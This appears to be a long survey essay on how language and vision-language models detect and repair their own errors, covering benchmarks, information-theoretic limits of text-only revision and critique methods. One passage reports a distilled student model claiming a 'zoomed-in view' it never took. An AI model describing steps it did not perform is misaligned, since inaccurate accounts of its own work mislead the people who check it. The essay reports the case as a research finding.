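Knowing where the errors were helped much less in a test from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4o mini repaired 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, 19.9% when a separate detector also marked the suspicious words, and about 20% when given the true locations. The main obstacle there was evidently the repair itself. Mistakes in the tasks that Tyen and colleagues used may be easier to fix once the wrong step is known, because those tasks involve short, mechanical operations.

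*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and repair separately in three older models, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model was asked to judge whether its wrong solutions were correct and, under a separate prompt, to verify and correct them. In a further test, each model was given its own guess about where the error was.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with the model's own hint |
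|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. It must often have reached the right answer by redoing the problem, even though it hadn't judged the old solution wrong when asked. So a developer can't always multiply a detection rate from one prompt by a repair rate from another, because the formula requires both rates to come from the same procedure.

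Li states in the summary that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with a hint and five without. Hints did hurt the other two models, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong place. Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which resist correction. This is plausible, and DeepSeek-Chat did have the highest accuracy and the lowest repair rate. However, it made only 30 errors, and the confidence interval for its repair rate, 6% to 35%, overlaps those of the other models. The experiment tested revision only on wrong answers, so it cannot show whether revision would have raised or lowered overall accuracy.

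### The same error, presented as someone else's

A model may also fail to correct an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting the same wrong statement either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply. The errors ranged from "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1 to mistakes inside long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

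1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

so that a model which recovers equally well in both cases scores zero. Fourteen models without special training in long reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. For Qwen3-32B in its ordinary mode, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. The word supplied no information about the problem, so the model must already have had what it needed to correct the error. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which seldom show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Models trained on long reasoning, where such corrections are common, had little or no blind spot.

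These results overstate what "Wait" would do in ordinary use, because every reply in the test contained an error. The test therefore could not show whether the word also leads models to abandon right answers. Inserted errors also differ from a model's own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, but it leaves most natural errors unexplained by the blind spot.

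Whether a model appears to correct itself can depend on whether researchers count explicit rejections of an error or correct final answers. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, repeated a wrong claim from a model's reasoning word for word as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but rejected 86.7% of them when they were presented as coming from the memory store. Each combination had only 30 problems. The change of source did not improve final answers, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake.

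Reasoning models write checks of this kind without being prompted to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the answer already given, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Together the passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy, so nearly all of the models' accuracy came from the first attempt. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after an answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failures, all of them formatting errors.

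### Why some tasks gain and others lose

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, though not every model on every task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations.

Some gains were very large. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. But its low starting score may be due to the set-up. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B started at 21.7% on GSM8K, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for the Qwen 2.5 model of that size before any revision. By Kamoi and colleagues' proposed standard, many of Zhang's GSM8K results probably show the effect of a second try after a poor first attempt.

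*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. The easiest to check was SAT, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Revision raised the accuracy of Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0% and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across the five models, at most 2.1% of all SAT answers went from right to wrong.

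The gains were smaller and less consistent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 1.2 points, though the gain was not significant, because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise even when a model spoils a larger share of its right answers than it corrects of its wrong ones.

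Stav and colleagues also compared 23 tasks within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two language models rated how easy each task's answers were to verify. The average gain from revision tended to be larger on tasks with easier-to-verify answers, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores rose 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell four points on film recommendations.

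Part of these gains may come from extra computation. For the open-ended questions in that collection, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the critic received detailed instructions to examine the reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote over the same number of answers. Extra attempts alone can't easily explain the SAT results, though, because a model that just tried again would also have replaced many right assignments with wrong ones.

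Models can therefore correct themselves without outside feedback, most reliably when the question contains what they need to check an answer. They also often fail when the whole question is in words. A low correction rate on images is thus weak evidence that text-only revision fails because the model lacks the picture, unless the rate improves when the model receives it. Success on SAT also does not carry over directly to images, because a SAT formula states every condition the answer must meet, while the question "How many chairs are there?" states none that would rule out five.

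## What a second pass in text can add

A critic can improve an answer about a picture by adding a fact the answer lacked or by working out something that follows from facts already in the text. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another, distinguishes these two kinds of improvement. It shows when a critic is limited by having only its weights and the earlier text, and in what sense text can hide a contradiction that a drawing exposes.

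### How much a text reveals about a picture

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If X and Y are unrelated, I(X; Y) is zero.

Suppose a model counts the chairs in 100 photographs of dining tables, 50 with five chairs and 50 with six. Before it answers, the uncertainty about the number of chairs in a randomly chosen photograph is one bit. The model answers "five" for all the five-chair photographs and for 25 of the six-chair photographs, where one chair is nearly hidden. It answers "six" for the remaining 25. An answer of "six" is always correct, so it leaves no uncertainty. An answer of "five" is correct two times out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits. The model answers "five" three quarters of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits,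 and the answers provide about 0.31 bits of information about the number of chairs.

A critic that reads the question and the answer "five" without seeing the photograph cannot tell the 50 right answers from the 25 wrong ones. Changing them all to "six" would correct 25 and spoil 50, and changing a random selection would still spoil two for every one it corrected, on average. The critic does best to leave them alone, which keeps accuracy at 75%.

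The general rule is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so no processing of Y can add information about X. Let V be the picture, Q the question, T the model's first text and R its revision. In revision without the image, the critic computes R from Q and T, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Therefore

I(V; R | Q) ≤ I(V; T | Q)

where the bar means that the question is already known. The weights do not appear because they are the same for every photograph. They hold a great deal about dining tables in general, but nothing that tells one photograph from another when the text is the same.

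Sampling more critiques does not remove this limit, because the randomness in sampling is unrelated to the picture. The inequality describes averages over many pictures, but *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a version for individual objects, in which randomised computation can increase information only with negligible probability.

With the image in view, the critic also has the image features v, and the limit becomes

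I(V; R | Q) ≤ I(V; v | Q).

The revision can then contain more information about the picture than the first text did, limited by what the encoder kept. If the features include the hidden chair, a critic could in principle sort all 75 answers of "five" correctly.

*MIRL* (2026), which proposes a training method for vision-language models, applies the same reasoning to a model's first answer. The model usually describes the image before it reasons, and *MIRL* argues that the final answer can contain no more information about the image than the description preserved. The argument is "by analogy" to the inequality, which guarantees this bound only if the model stops using the image after describing it.

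### When accuracy rises without information

A revision can be more accurate than the first answer without violating the inequality, because the limit applies to the whole first text, including the reasoning. If the reasoning lists six chairs by position but then counts five, a critic can recount the list and correct the answer to six. The new answer contains more information about the photograph than the old answer did, but no more than the list.

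A text may also identify a picture well enough for a critic to correct errors using knowledge from training. If the model writes that it is looking at the *Mona Lisa* and then describes her hands wrongly, the critic can correct the description without seeing the image.

Accuracy can even rise while information falls. Suppose that 20 of the 100 photographs show five chairs and 80 show six. The model answers "five" for all of the 20 and for 40 of the 80, and "six" for the rest, so it is right 60 times. A critic biased toward six chairs at such tables changes every "five" to "six", which makes 80 answers right. But the revised answer is the same for every photograph, so it carries no information about how many chairs any one of them shows.

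A gain from revision is therefore weak evidence that a critic noticed anything in the pictures. A better test uses pairs of pictures that lead to the same first text but need different answers. Without the image, the critic has the same chance of giving a particular answer for either picture, so its chances of being right on the two pictures cannot add up to more than 100%.

### What computation can add

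Under the data processing inequality, a text already contains every conclusion that follows from it, however long the conclusion would take to work out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this makes classical information theory a poor guide to what real learners gain. For example, mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and AlphaZero became superhuman at board games from the rules and its own practice. Their alternative measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and computation can increase it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes a similar point about the language model BERT, whose internal representation of a sentence contains exactly the same information about any task as the sentence itself but is much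 more useful to models that take it as input.

Two circles show how this works in revision. A model correctly reads from a diagram that one circle has its centre at (0, 0) and the other at (5, 0), and that each has a radius of 3. It then writes that they are separate. The centres are 5 apart and the radii add up to

3 + 3 = 6 > 5,

so the circles overlap. They cross where x = 2.5 and y = ±√(9 − 6.25), or about ±1.66. A critic with no picture can find the error by doing this sum, because the four facts that settle the question are in the text. What the first text lacked was the calculation.

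A drawing would expose the same error, but it is also computed from the text. If D is a drawing made only from T, then

I(V; D | Q) ≤ I(V; T | Q)

and the drawing contains no more information about the original picture than the text did. So text can hide a contradiction only in the sense that the model has not yet worked it out. A renderer helps because it does some of the working out. Arithmetic is sometimes the better check. If the centres were 5.99 apart, the circles would overlap by 0.01, which is half a pixel in a drawing with 50 pixels to the unit.

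The other way a drawing can help is through comparison with the original. In the system that Sun and colleagues built, the critic's report is

h = C(V_orig, V_state, I)

where C is the critic, V_orig is the original image, V_state is the drawing and I is, in their notation, the task instruction. New information about the picture can enter only through V_orig.

*Figure It Out* (Chen, Meng and Zhou, 2025) uses competition mathematics problems stated entirely in words, so any drawing has to come from the text and there is no original to compare it with. In one condition, an image generator drew a picture from the problem, and the base model, Qwen3-VL-32B, received it along with the question. In another, reinforcement learning taught the model to write and run code as it reasoned, with or without seeing the diagrams the code produced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME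 2025, an American school competition with 30 problems, and on BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100.

| Condition | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.2 | 43 |
| Base model with a picture from Bagel | 64.3 | 41 |
| Base model with a picture from Qwen-Image | 62.9 | 41 |
| Trained to reason in text only | 69.2 or 73.3 | 46 |
| Trained to run code, text results only | 76.7 | 47 |
| Trained to run code, text results and diagrams | 79.3 | 54 |

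The paper gives two different scores for text-only training on AIME 2025. Compared with either score, generated pictures did not help, but running code did, even when it returned only text. One would expect this if the benefit comes from calculation, since an image generator does not enforce a problem's geometry. Diagrams drawn by the code also helped, most clearly on BeyondAIME, where the difference was seven problems. They contained nothing the code had not determined, but the result may have been easier for the model to use in that form. The experiment measures how well models solve problems and does not count how many wrong answers they corrected.

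### Errors of reading and errors of inference

The chairs and the circles are different kinds of error. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines a perceptual failure as one where the evidence a model extracts from an image lacks what the decision depends on. In a process failure, the model has the evidence but doesn't give the answer that the right procedure would derive from it. Revising without the image also requires that the model has written the evidence down.

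A critic without the image can correct a faulty inference if the model read and wrote down the underlying facts correctly. It can also correct a misreading if the other facts in the text determine the right value. Suppose a model copies a table of numbers with its totals and writes 17 where the image has 12. The row and column containing that number each add up to five more than their totals, so the critic can find the wrong cell where they cross and subtract five. A photograph of chairs has no such totals, so the critic can't correct a miscount this way.

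| Error | What the first text contains | Repair without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping circles called separate | both centres and both radii | yes, by arithmetic |
| Six listed chairs added up to five | all six chairs | yes, by recounting |
| One misread number in a table with totals | figures that determine the number | yes, by subtraction |
| Triangle angles read as 70°, 60° and 60° | a contradiction, but not its source | detection only |
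| Hidden chair left out of the count | nothing that separates five from six | a guess only |

Published error categories don't quite follow this line. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) counts any wrong number of objects as a perception error, along with misidentified objects, wrong colours or sizes, wrong spatial relations and misread text. The uncounted chair belongs there, but listing six chairs and then adding them up to five would be an inference error. *MMErroR* (2026) distinguishes visual perception errors from misused knowledge, misunderstood questions and faulty reasoning. A critic without the image could in principle repair any of the last three, because it has the question, the reasoning and its own knowledge.

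In an analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about figures, *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of the wrong answers to perception. It also notes that the steps built on a misreading may look consistent, in which case a critic without the image would have no contradiction to find. Such a critic would therefore be mostly unable to correct roughly half of the model's errors. It could correct the rest, though it might still miss them.

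Checking a text for consistency can also do harm. If the second circle was really centred at (7, 0) and the model misread it as (5, 0), its answer that the circles are separate was right by luck, and a critic that does the arithmetic correctly will change the right answer to a wrong one. *Do You See Me* (2025) reports perception errors in 29.0% of the responses in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in its test, gave the correct final answer. Only 54.8% of the correct responses had no errors of any type, though not every such error would mislead a critic.

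### Imagining shapes from words

A language model may be unable to do the spatial work even when the text contains the necessary facts. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tested this ability with a task that psychologists have long thought requires mental pictures. In one item the solver imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Twelve of the 60 items came from a 1989 experiment, and McCarty and Morales wrote the other 48 themselves so that models could not have seen them in training.

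One hundred people each heard 15 of the items and answered without drawing anything. Other participants and the researchers then rated how well each answer fitted the final shape, on a scale from 1 to 5. People averaged 2.85. Among the models, o3 scored 3.13, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65, while Claude Opus 4.1 was close to the human average and all four open-weight models scored lower than people. McCarty and Morales report that o3 beat people significantly, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the 0.0028 threshold they set to allow for multiple comparisons. The p-values for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are well below that threshold.

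Longer reasoning is more relevant to revision. GPT-5 averaged 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. The instructions were the same each time, so the improvement came from more computation, not new information about the shape. When o3 had to generate and consider an image at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. The images came from the same words, and image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes.

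The experiment does not show what happens inside the models. McCarty and Morales consider that the models may reason purely in language-like form, that training on images may have shaped this language, or that the models may form something like pictures internally. Whichever is right, the input and the written reasoning were text. But nobody asked the models to find or fix a mistake, and they had no picture to misread. The results therefore concern only the part of solving that I have called inference from given facts.

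### Training a model to do without the pictures

Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, trained a model to reason in text as if it had been given intermediate images. They first trained a teacher model on worked solutions that alternate written steps with images, such as a crop of the relevant area or the next position in a game. They then trained a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word when given only the original image and the text. Both models were built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Where an intermediate image corresponded to part of the original, they also trained the student to direct its attention to that part.

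On 800 held-out problems, covering graph algorithms, pattern puzzles, Tetris-like puzzles and visual search, the student answered 75.5% correctly, the teacher 61.2% and the untrained base model 57.6%. The teacher had learned to rely on intermediate images and had none during the test, so these scores do not show that text works better than pictures. Yang and colleagues also do not report how a model trained on the written steps alone would have done on these problems.

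They do report that comparison for a broader set of visual tests. The base model averaged 57.8%, training on the written steps alone gave 56.2%, and the student reached 61.8%. Without the training on where to look, the student reached only 57.1%, slightly below the base model. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore came from better use of the original image, which stayed in view throughout. The result is also fragile, since three other weightings of the training signals averaged between 56.2% and 56.7%, and each experiment used a single training run.

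The remaining errors fit the distinction between reading and inference fairly well. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers into categories, and the table compares the student with a model trained only on the written steps.

| Type of error | Written steps alone | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and grounding | 366 | 364 |
| Spatial and global context | 241 | 193 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 941 | 872 |
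| Task and answer consistency | 199 | 179 |

Perception errors hardly changed, while spatial errors fell by a fifth. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method cannot replace better perception. About a fifth of the errors in their study are perception errors, compared with half in the MathVista analysis, so the share of errors that text could fix depends heavily on the test and on how the researchers classify errors.

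The student has a habit of describing visual steps it did not take. When asked how many white flowers a picture contained, it correctly answered two, but wrote that a "zoomed-in view" revealed them. There was no zoomed-in view, and the phrase came from the teacher's training examples. A critic with only the text would take it as a report of a closer look. Like the imagery experiment, this one tests solving, because the student answered only once and improved through training rather than by revising a first attempt.

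### Drawing with characters

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) comes closer to a test of revision. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained only on text, to draw pictures out of typed characters. Such a drawing is part of the model's own text, so it can inspect and improve a draft without an image encoder. The tasks were to draw four single objects (including a dog and a lacrosse stick), six hybrids (such as a fish crossed with an aeroplane), and short animations of colliding pool balls or a ball fired from a cannon. The model made ten attempts in each category.

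The model seldom improved a draft and usually discarded the drawing and started again. The final picture often differed from the last draft in the model's reasoning, even when the model had labelled that draft as final. Sometimes it proposed a change and then produced exactly the same drawing. But it reused parts of earlier drafts for the lacrosse stick, and for the fish-aeroplane it settled on a view from above and made small adjustments. The hybrids should have required more work than the single objects, but the responses for them were shorter, averaging 7,200 characters compared with 9,000.

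In the animations, the model usually got the mathematics right but most often got the frames wrong. In one pool-table problem, a ball moving at (4, 1) hits a stationary ball of equal mass along the direction (12, 3). The model correctly worked out that the moving ball gives up its speed along that direction, which is 51/√153. Since (12, 3) points the same way as (4, 1), the first ball stops and the second moves off at (4, 1). The model sometimes wrote thousands of tokens of equations without drawing a draft.

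These failures may reflect difficulty with drawing more than with spatial reasoning. The model has to produce a two-dimensional picture one character at a time, line by line, and the researchers acknowledge that it might understand a scene it cannot draw. They also judged the drafts by reading them and did not count how often a redraft fixed a particular fault. They found that this model, released in January 2025, rarely checked and corrected its drawings, even though every character of them was in its context.

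## How well vision-language models find and fix their own errors

A vision-language model that misreads an image may fail to notice its error, and may fail to fix it even when someone points it out. Researchers can separate these two failures by giving the model reliable help with one part of the task and measuring how well it does the rest.

### Human critiques and model critiques

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written critiques with model-written ones. The questions were about images and came from 18 existing datasets, covering subjects including mathematics, science, text recognition and spatial relations. Seven models gave 1,645 answers, each with a chain of thought of at most five steps. Three annotators marked every step as right or wrong and explained each error. They found that 502 final answers were wrong, and that 179 of the right ones had at least one wrong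 step in their reasoning.

A model acting as critic had to do what the annotators did: judge each step, explain what was wrong with the bad ones, and judge the final answer. For each of these three jobs, *VISCO* uses an F1 score, which is high only if the critic catches most real errors and raises few false alarms. The overall critique score is

(F1_answer × F1_step × F1_explanation)^(1/3)

so a critic that guesses the verdicts well but explains them badly still scores low. Human experts scored 86.5 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.4.

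The models then revised the answers, once using the human critiques and once using their own. The correction gain is the share of wrong answers that a model corrected minus the share of right answers that it made wrong.

| Model | Critique score | Correction gain, human critiques | Correction gain, own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
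| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 |

Wu, Ding and colleagues conclude that critique is the bottleneck. This seems right for the first three models, which could repair most errors once someone had pointed them out. Qwen2-VL-72B also had trouble with repair. It criticised answers better than the 7-billion-parameter version but made much poorer use of the human critiques.

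However, the large gains from human critiques don't prove that the models could have found the right visual details themselves. The critiques included a verdict on the final answer, which showed the models which answers to leave alone. Annotators who explained a misreading may also have described what the picture really shows, which would have corrected the error as well as identifying it.

The figures for the models' own critiques may overstate how well the models would correct themselves. The answers came from a fixed set of seven models, so a model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was revising other models' work, and Tsui found that models correct an error more readily when it appears to come from someone else.

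A positive correction gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 2.3 to 1, so by the accounting formula given earlier, revision helps only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A model that fixed 25% of the wrong answers and spoiled 15% of the right ones would have a gain of 10 but lose almost three points of accuracy. With a gain of 28.8, GPT-4o must have improved its accuracy unless it spoiled more than about 22% of the right answers. Nine of the 23 models that attempted the task had a negative gain with their own critiques, so their accuracy must have fallen.

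### What the critics missed

Models were worse at critiquing perception than reasoning. GPT-4o scored 46.8 on tasks that mainly test perception and 55.7 on those that mainly test reasoning, whereas human experts did slightly better on perception. Wu, Ding and colleagues also examined 100 faulty critiques by hand. Even on the reasoning tasks, 38% of the models' errors came from misperception alone, and another 22% from misperception combined with bad reasoning.

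The critics also approved too many wrong steps and answers. LLaVA-1.6-34B judged only 5.7% of its inputs incorrect, although 24% of the steps and 31% of the final answers were wrong. But after finding an error, a critic tended to reject the steps that followed, even those that did not depend on the error. In one example, the critic rejected step 5 because of a mistake in step 4, although step 5 was based on step 3.

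Vision-language models can stay confident even when they cannot see the evidence clearly. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the part of an image that held the evidence. The models' accuracy fell steeply, but their confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens they wrote, hardly changed. A developer who used low confidence to decide which answers to recheck would miss many of these errors.

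Some models doubt their own answers too much instead of approving them too readily. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw a box around a described object and then to say whether the box was correct. Even for correct boxes, it gave "yes" an average probability of only about 0.40. The correlation between its confidence and whether the box was correct was only about 0.22. Such a model doubts correct and incorrect answers almost equally, so making it more or less suspicious would not help much.

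Tripathy and Krishnan also show how the correct answer can influence an evaluation unnoticed. After training the model to revise its boxes, they recorded an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 79.6% for the original model's first attempt. But for each picture, the scoring program had kept the box closest to the correct one. When they scored the last box instead, accuracy was 64.0%, or 73.9% after further training. The model sometimes produced a better box but could not identify it.

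### Checking each step against the image

Wu, Ding and colleagues devised a procedure called LookBack to make critics look more carefully at the image. It goes through the chain of thought one step at a time and turns each fact into a question. If a step states that a toilet is directly behind a cat and that the cat is not turning away from it, the model answers "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" and "Is the cat turning away from the toilet?" from the original image. The model then compares its answers with the step and writes the critique.

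| Model | Perception critique, ordinary | Perception critique, LookBack | Correction gain, ordinary | Correction gain, LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 14.7 | 29.5 | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 15.0 | 37.2 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.3 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 |

All four models improved and judged more of their inputs incorrect. They received no crop, drawing or measurement, so LookBack is still text-only revision with the image in view. It adds to the evidence that such revision can draw on more than the knowledge stored in the models' weights. Asking about one fact at a time, without the surrounding argument, led the models to use some of the evidence in the image tokens that an ordinary critique had left unused.

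LookBack requires many more calls to the model than an ordinary critique does, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra computation. Even with LookBack, GPT-4o's correction gain of 34.9 is less than half of what it achieved with human critiques.

### Voting versus choosing

A model can also check its work by writing several answers and choosing the best. If one of the answers is right, the model doesn't have to repair anything, so this tests its judgement more directly. A majority vote over the same number of answers is a natural comparison because it doesn't use the model's judgement to choose.

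Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, made this comparison on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista. They tested five models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and one ordinary model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on GeoQA. Each model wrote four or eight answers, then read them all and picked one, either with or without the image. The table gives the percentage of GeoQA questions answered correctly when the models wrote four answers. "One answer" means a single attempt in which the model always took the most probable next token.

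| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Own choice, image in view | Own choice, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Voting did better than either form of choosing for four of these six models, and for every model in the other three sets of results. VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy was almost 17 points lower when it chose among four answers than when it gave only one. With eight answers, its accuracy from choosing fell further, to 23.5%, while its accuracy from voting rose to 48.3%.

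Poor judgement may not fully explain that collapse. Wu, Li and colleagues observe that the two VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again when they should have been judging the answers. The models failed to detect errors, but the prompt also made detection hard. It told them to reply "I choose response [number] because", so a model that obeyed had to choose before writing out any comparison.

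Wu, Li and colleagues go on to claim that the models verify their answers better when they cannot see the image. Their own results do not support this. In the table above it is true only of the two VLAA-Thinker models. The full results are evenly split:

| Test | Samples | Better with image | Better without image | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GeoQA | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MathVista | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
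| MathVista | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Averaged over all 21 comparisons, the results with and without the image differ by less than a tenth of a point. Many of the individual differences are also tiny. For example, 0.7 points on GeoQA is about five questions. The largest difference was on MathVista with four samples, where VLAA-Thinker-7B chose correctly 65.5% of the time with the image and 58.2% without it.

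Giving these models the image did not consistently help them judge their answers, even though the questions were about that image. This fits the finding of Osaka and colleagues that a model can end up working from its own text once the facts are written down. The candidate answers already describe the figure, so a model that relies on those descriptions has little need for the figure itself.

The "aha moment" of the title is a passage where a model stops to check its work or abandons an approach. Another model judged which answers contained one. In 2.7% to 19.5% of cases where a model's chosen answer was wrong, depending on the model, one of its other answers was right and contained an aha moment. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that aha moments bring no measurable gain. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because models may backtrack more often on questions they find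 hard.

A vote is not a neutral baseline either, as Zheng and Kurban (2026) found in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* when they tried to build a better way of choosing answers. Their method shows the model slightly altered copies of an image, for instance cropped or with a changed brightness, and favours the answers that recur, on the idea that an answer based on the picture should survive such changes better than a guess. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 86.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.4% with a vote over chains of thought.

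However, the answers to the altered copies were short and came without a chain of thought. When Zheng and Kurban collected equally short answers to the unaltered image and added them to the vote, accuracy was 87.6%. Almost all of the improvement had therefore come from the short answers, perhaps partly because these match the expected wording more easily. The altered copies did not reliably help on the three other tests. Stability under these alterations did depend on the image, but it did not predict which questions the method would do better on than the vote.

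### Naming a region with perfect feedback

An earlier experiment measured how well models could fix their errors when told exactly which answers were wrong. In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) marked regions in 100 crowded scenes and asked models to name what each region contained, out of 150 categories such as "sink" or "bathtub". The models then revised their answers after one of three prompts: an instruction to review and refine the answer, a yes or no from a program that knew the correct name, or a yes or no from a second copy of the same model, which looked at a crop or a marked copy of the image. The table shows the percentage of regions named correctly.

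| Model | First answer | After plain review | After own yes-or-no check | After correct yes-or-no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

Plain review lowered accuracy for all four models in the table, and for three of them on a second set of images. GPT-4V lost 17 points. The failure was in detecting errors, since the models abandoned many right answers along with the wrong ones. Plain review ran for three rounds, while the other methods ran for up to five, or three for GPT-4V.

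Even correct feedback left most of the errors in place. Assuming that the models kept their right answers, LLaVA-1.5 fixed 27% of its wrong ones after five rounds, and GPT-4V fixed 22% after three. The feedback let the models rule out the first name, but they still could not read the image well enough to recognise the object. In a separate test, the open models were given the correct name. LLaVA-1.5 then answered correctly 94.8% of the time, but ViP-LLaVA only 75.0%, so some of the failures were unrelated to vision.

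The models' own yes-or-no checks did better than plain review, though the gains were small. For LLaVA-1.5, the error-spotting score rose from 51.1 with plain review to 61.7 with the best form of check. The checker received both a simpler question and an altered picture, so these scores don't show how much each change contributed.

### Emotional prompts

If models have evidence that they fail to use, the right wording might get them to use it. *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests emotional language. One model answers a question, and a separate verifier model decides whether to accept the answer. If the verifier rejects it, the first model gets the question again with an expression of feeling in front of it, and the verifier chooses between the old and new answers. Negative, low-energy feelings such as sadness worked best.

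The clearest visual result came from MMVP, a benchmark of paired, similar-looking images that gives credit only when a model answers correctly for both. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 41.3% to 45.3%. Nobody told the models what was in the images, so they must have been able to extract more from the images than their first answers showed.

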